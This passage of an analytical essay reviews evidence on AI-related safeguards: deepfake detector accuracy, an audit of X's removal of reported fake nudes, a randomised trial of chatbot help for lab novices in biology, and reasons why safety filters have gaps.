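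Part of the gap was easy to close. When the researchers retrained open detectors on some of the new material, the best reached 75 percent accuracy on video and 86 percent on audio, close to the commercial products. Their retrained image detectors lagged behind, but Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned one of them and raised its accuracy from 63 to 81 percent. The detector had scored 63 percent by calling every image fake, since about that share of the test images were fake, so 81 percent is a real improvement but less impressive than it sounds.

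By 2026 researchers had moved away from the old test sets. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), one newer benchmark covers 40 modern ways of making fakes, and others contain millions of images or videos from commercial generators. Detectors still perform poorly. The best ones did little better than guessing on one set of images that had fooled people, and simple changes in picture quality defeated most open detectors on another set.

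When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine images than fake ones. The best commercial image detector found 71 percent of the fakes, and 99 percent of the images it flagged were fake. If about 63 percent of the images were fake, it must have wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the genuine ones. At that rate, on a website where one image in a thousand was fake, only about one flag in twenty would be correct. This is a reason to use detectors on material that someone already finds suspicious, as a newspaper would, rather than to delete pictures automatically.

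Detection, like labelling, does little for the victims of deepfake pornography. It is more useful against political fakes and fraud. But voice-cloning fraud usually happens on private calls, which journalists don't send to checking services, so even Deepfake-Eval-2024 is weak evidence of how well detectors would work on those calls.

### Asking X to remove a fake nude

Researchers can test a removal rule by posting something that breaks it and then reporting the post. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* on X, whose policy had banned sexual deepfakes since at least December 2021. They generated nude pictures of five women who didn't exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts.

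The researchers then reported each post separately, writing as the woman in the picture. For five of the accounts, they used X's form for nonconsensual nudity. For the other five, they claimed copyright infringement. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright complaints.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, and the fastest removal took about 13 hours. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts. In the other group, X removed none of the 25 pictures in three weeks, took no action against the accounts and didn't respond to the reports.

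Counting fifty posts makes the result look more certain than it is, because X seems to have handled reports in batches. It's safer to count accounts rather than posts. If X had acted on five of the ten accounts regardless of the type of complaint, the chance of all five being in the copyright group would be 1 in 252, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

It isn't entirely clear why X ignored the nudity reports. Its nudity form, unlike its copyright form, asked for official identification, and the women in the pictures didn't exist, so they had no genuine documents. That may be why X ignored the reports, though it never asked for better proof. X may also have had more urgent cases, since the posts averaged only about eight views. The study covers only one platform in 2024, when its owner was relaxing moderation, and all the pictures showed young white women.

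Even so, the result is strong evidence that a company's rule can exist for years without protecting anyone. X was able to remove a picture within about a day, well inside the 48 hours the Take It Down Act now allows, so the obstacle wasn't technical. Li told the University of Michigan's news service that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

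Copyright complaints can't solve the problem, though. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, point out that copyright law was designed to protect copyright holders. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a victim can't use the law against a picture an abuser took. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, which could be dangerous for someone escaping a violent partner.

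Copyright complaints are probably also easier to decide. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) reports interviews with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise under the EU's Digital Services Act. One that reported intellectual property violations had a very high success rate, and explained that such cases were more "black and white" than, for example, political content. It is much harder for a moderator to tell whether someone consented to a nude picture, especially on a platform that allows consensual pornography.

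The Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. No published audit since then appears to have repeated the experiment on X, so it's unknown whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. The available studies cover the complaint forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms in the week before the duty took effect. All but Apple's App Store had some way to report a fake nude. X had added an option that named the Act, but none of the reporting options in Snapchat's app mentioned deepfakes.

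Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went step by step through the reporting process on seven platforms between February and May 2026. They found it confusing and likely to distress victims, who had to find each copy of an image and report it again on every platform. Most platforms left a reported image up while they considered the complaint. X's policy still referred to pictures that someone had "taken", a word that fits generated images poorly.

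The 13 victims interviewed for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) described the reporting systems as hostile, opaque and ineffective. So few interviews can't show how common this is, but they fit what the X audit found.

Harlan and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many images they remove. Outsiders will therefore have to test the Act. A good audit would repeat the experiment on X with a third group of reports filed under the Act. It would also include reports of some lawful pictures, with the consent of the people in them, to measure how often platforms delete such pictures by mistake, as free-speech groups fear they will.

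### Whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory

Tests of refusals measure whether a chatbot gives out dangerous information, not whether the information would help anyone do harm. The best evidence on whether it would help comes from a randomised trial in biology, the subject for which companies have built their strictest filters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

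The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they involved a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Participants got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were available without their safety classifiers, so participants didn't need a jailbreak. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

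The main measure was success in all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped.

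Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI found it less helpful at the end than they had near the start.

These figures put a rough limit on what a refusal could have achieved. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, then about 30 percent of the novices who succeed with it would have failed without it (1 − 1/1.42), and a perfect refusal would stop at most that share. At the top of the plausible range, the share would be about 62 percent. Neither figure includes people who would never have tried without a chatbot to encourage them.

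The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had expected 19 percent of people to finish the central tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI might help more with those steps than with the tasks tested, or less.

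The study also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They might gain more from a chatbot because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, or less because they already know the procedures. The study also used models from mid-2025. Participants struggled most where the AI invented incorrect genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues warn that specialised tools had already reduced such errors by the time of publication.

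The trial is most useful as a check on text-only tests. The same models had outscored experts on written questions about laboratory problems, and anyone relying on those scores would have expected a much bigger effect. The trial does not show that the companies were wrong to put weapons first, or that the filters are worth the difficulties they cause biology students. Both judgments still depend on how likely a catastrophe is, which a trial of 153 people cannot measure.

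### What explains the gaps

The weapons filters come closest to being well targeted. They cover a narrow subject, and the only developer to publish rates for both successful jailbreaks and wrong refusals reported that both were low. Removing sexual images within two days also looks achievable, given how fast X handled copyright complaints. A first scandal had little to do with either result. Companies chose to filter for weapons because an attack could be so severe, and X acted quickly on copyright complaints because a 1998 law required it to.

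Deepfake detectors are the clearest case of a safeguard whose gaps reflect the technology's first notorious use. Early test sets consisted largely of altered faces, and many video detectors assume that a fake video shows a false face throughout. Even Deepfake-Eval-2024, which Chandra and colleagues built to correct the old test sets, leaves out pictures and videos without a realistic face, so it can't measure how well detectors spot a fake flood or explosion.

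Convenience is part of the same explanation, because ready-made face-swap data let new researchers start at once and compare their results with everyone else's. These are two of the increasing returns that Pierson describes. But the detectors improved quickly once someone retrained them, so switching to new data took little effort. The field kept using old fakes more because it was slow to collect new ones than because it was locked in.

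Cost explains more of the failings of toxicity filters than Tay does. Tay helped make toxicity what researchers measured, but they did not have to use labellers who mistook African-American English for abuse. Crowdworkers were cheap to hire, and labellers who knew the dialect would have cost more.

Stable Diffusion's developers could have extended its filter to violence by storing a few more embeddings, which takes almost no work or computing power. Choosing the thresholds would have been harder, since a filter that blocks gore will also block some war photographs and horror films. Developers who cared about violence as much as nudity would probably have tried anyway, so the omission reflects their priorities. But the filter doesn't distinguish real people from invented ones, which suggests that those priorities came from an old unease about pornography rather than the scandal of 2017.
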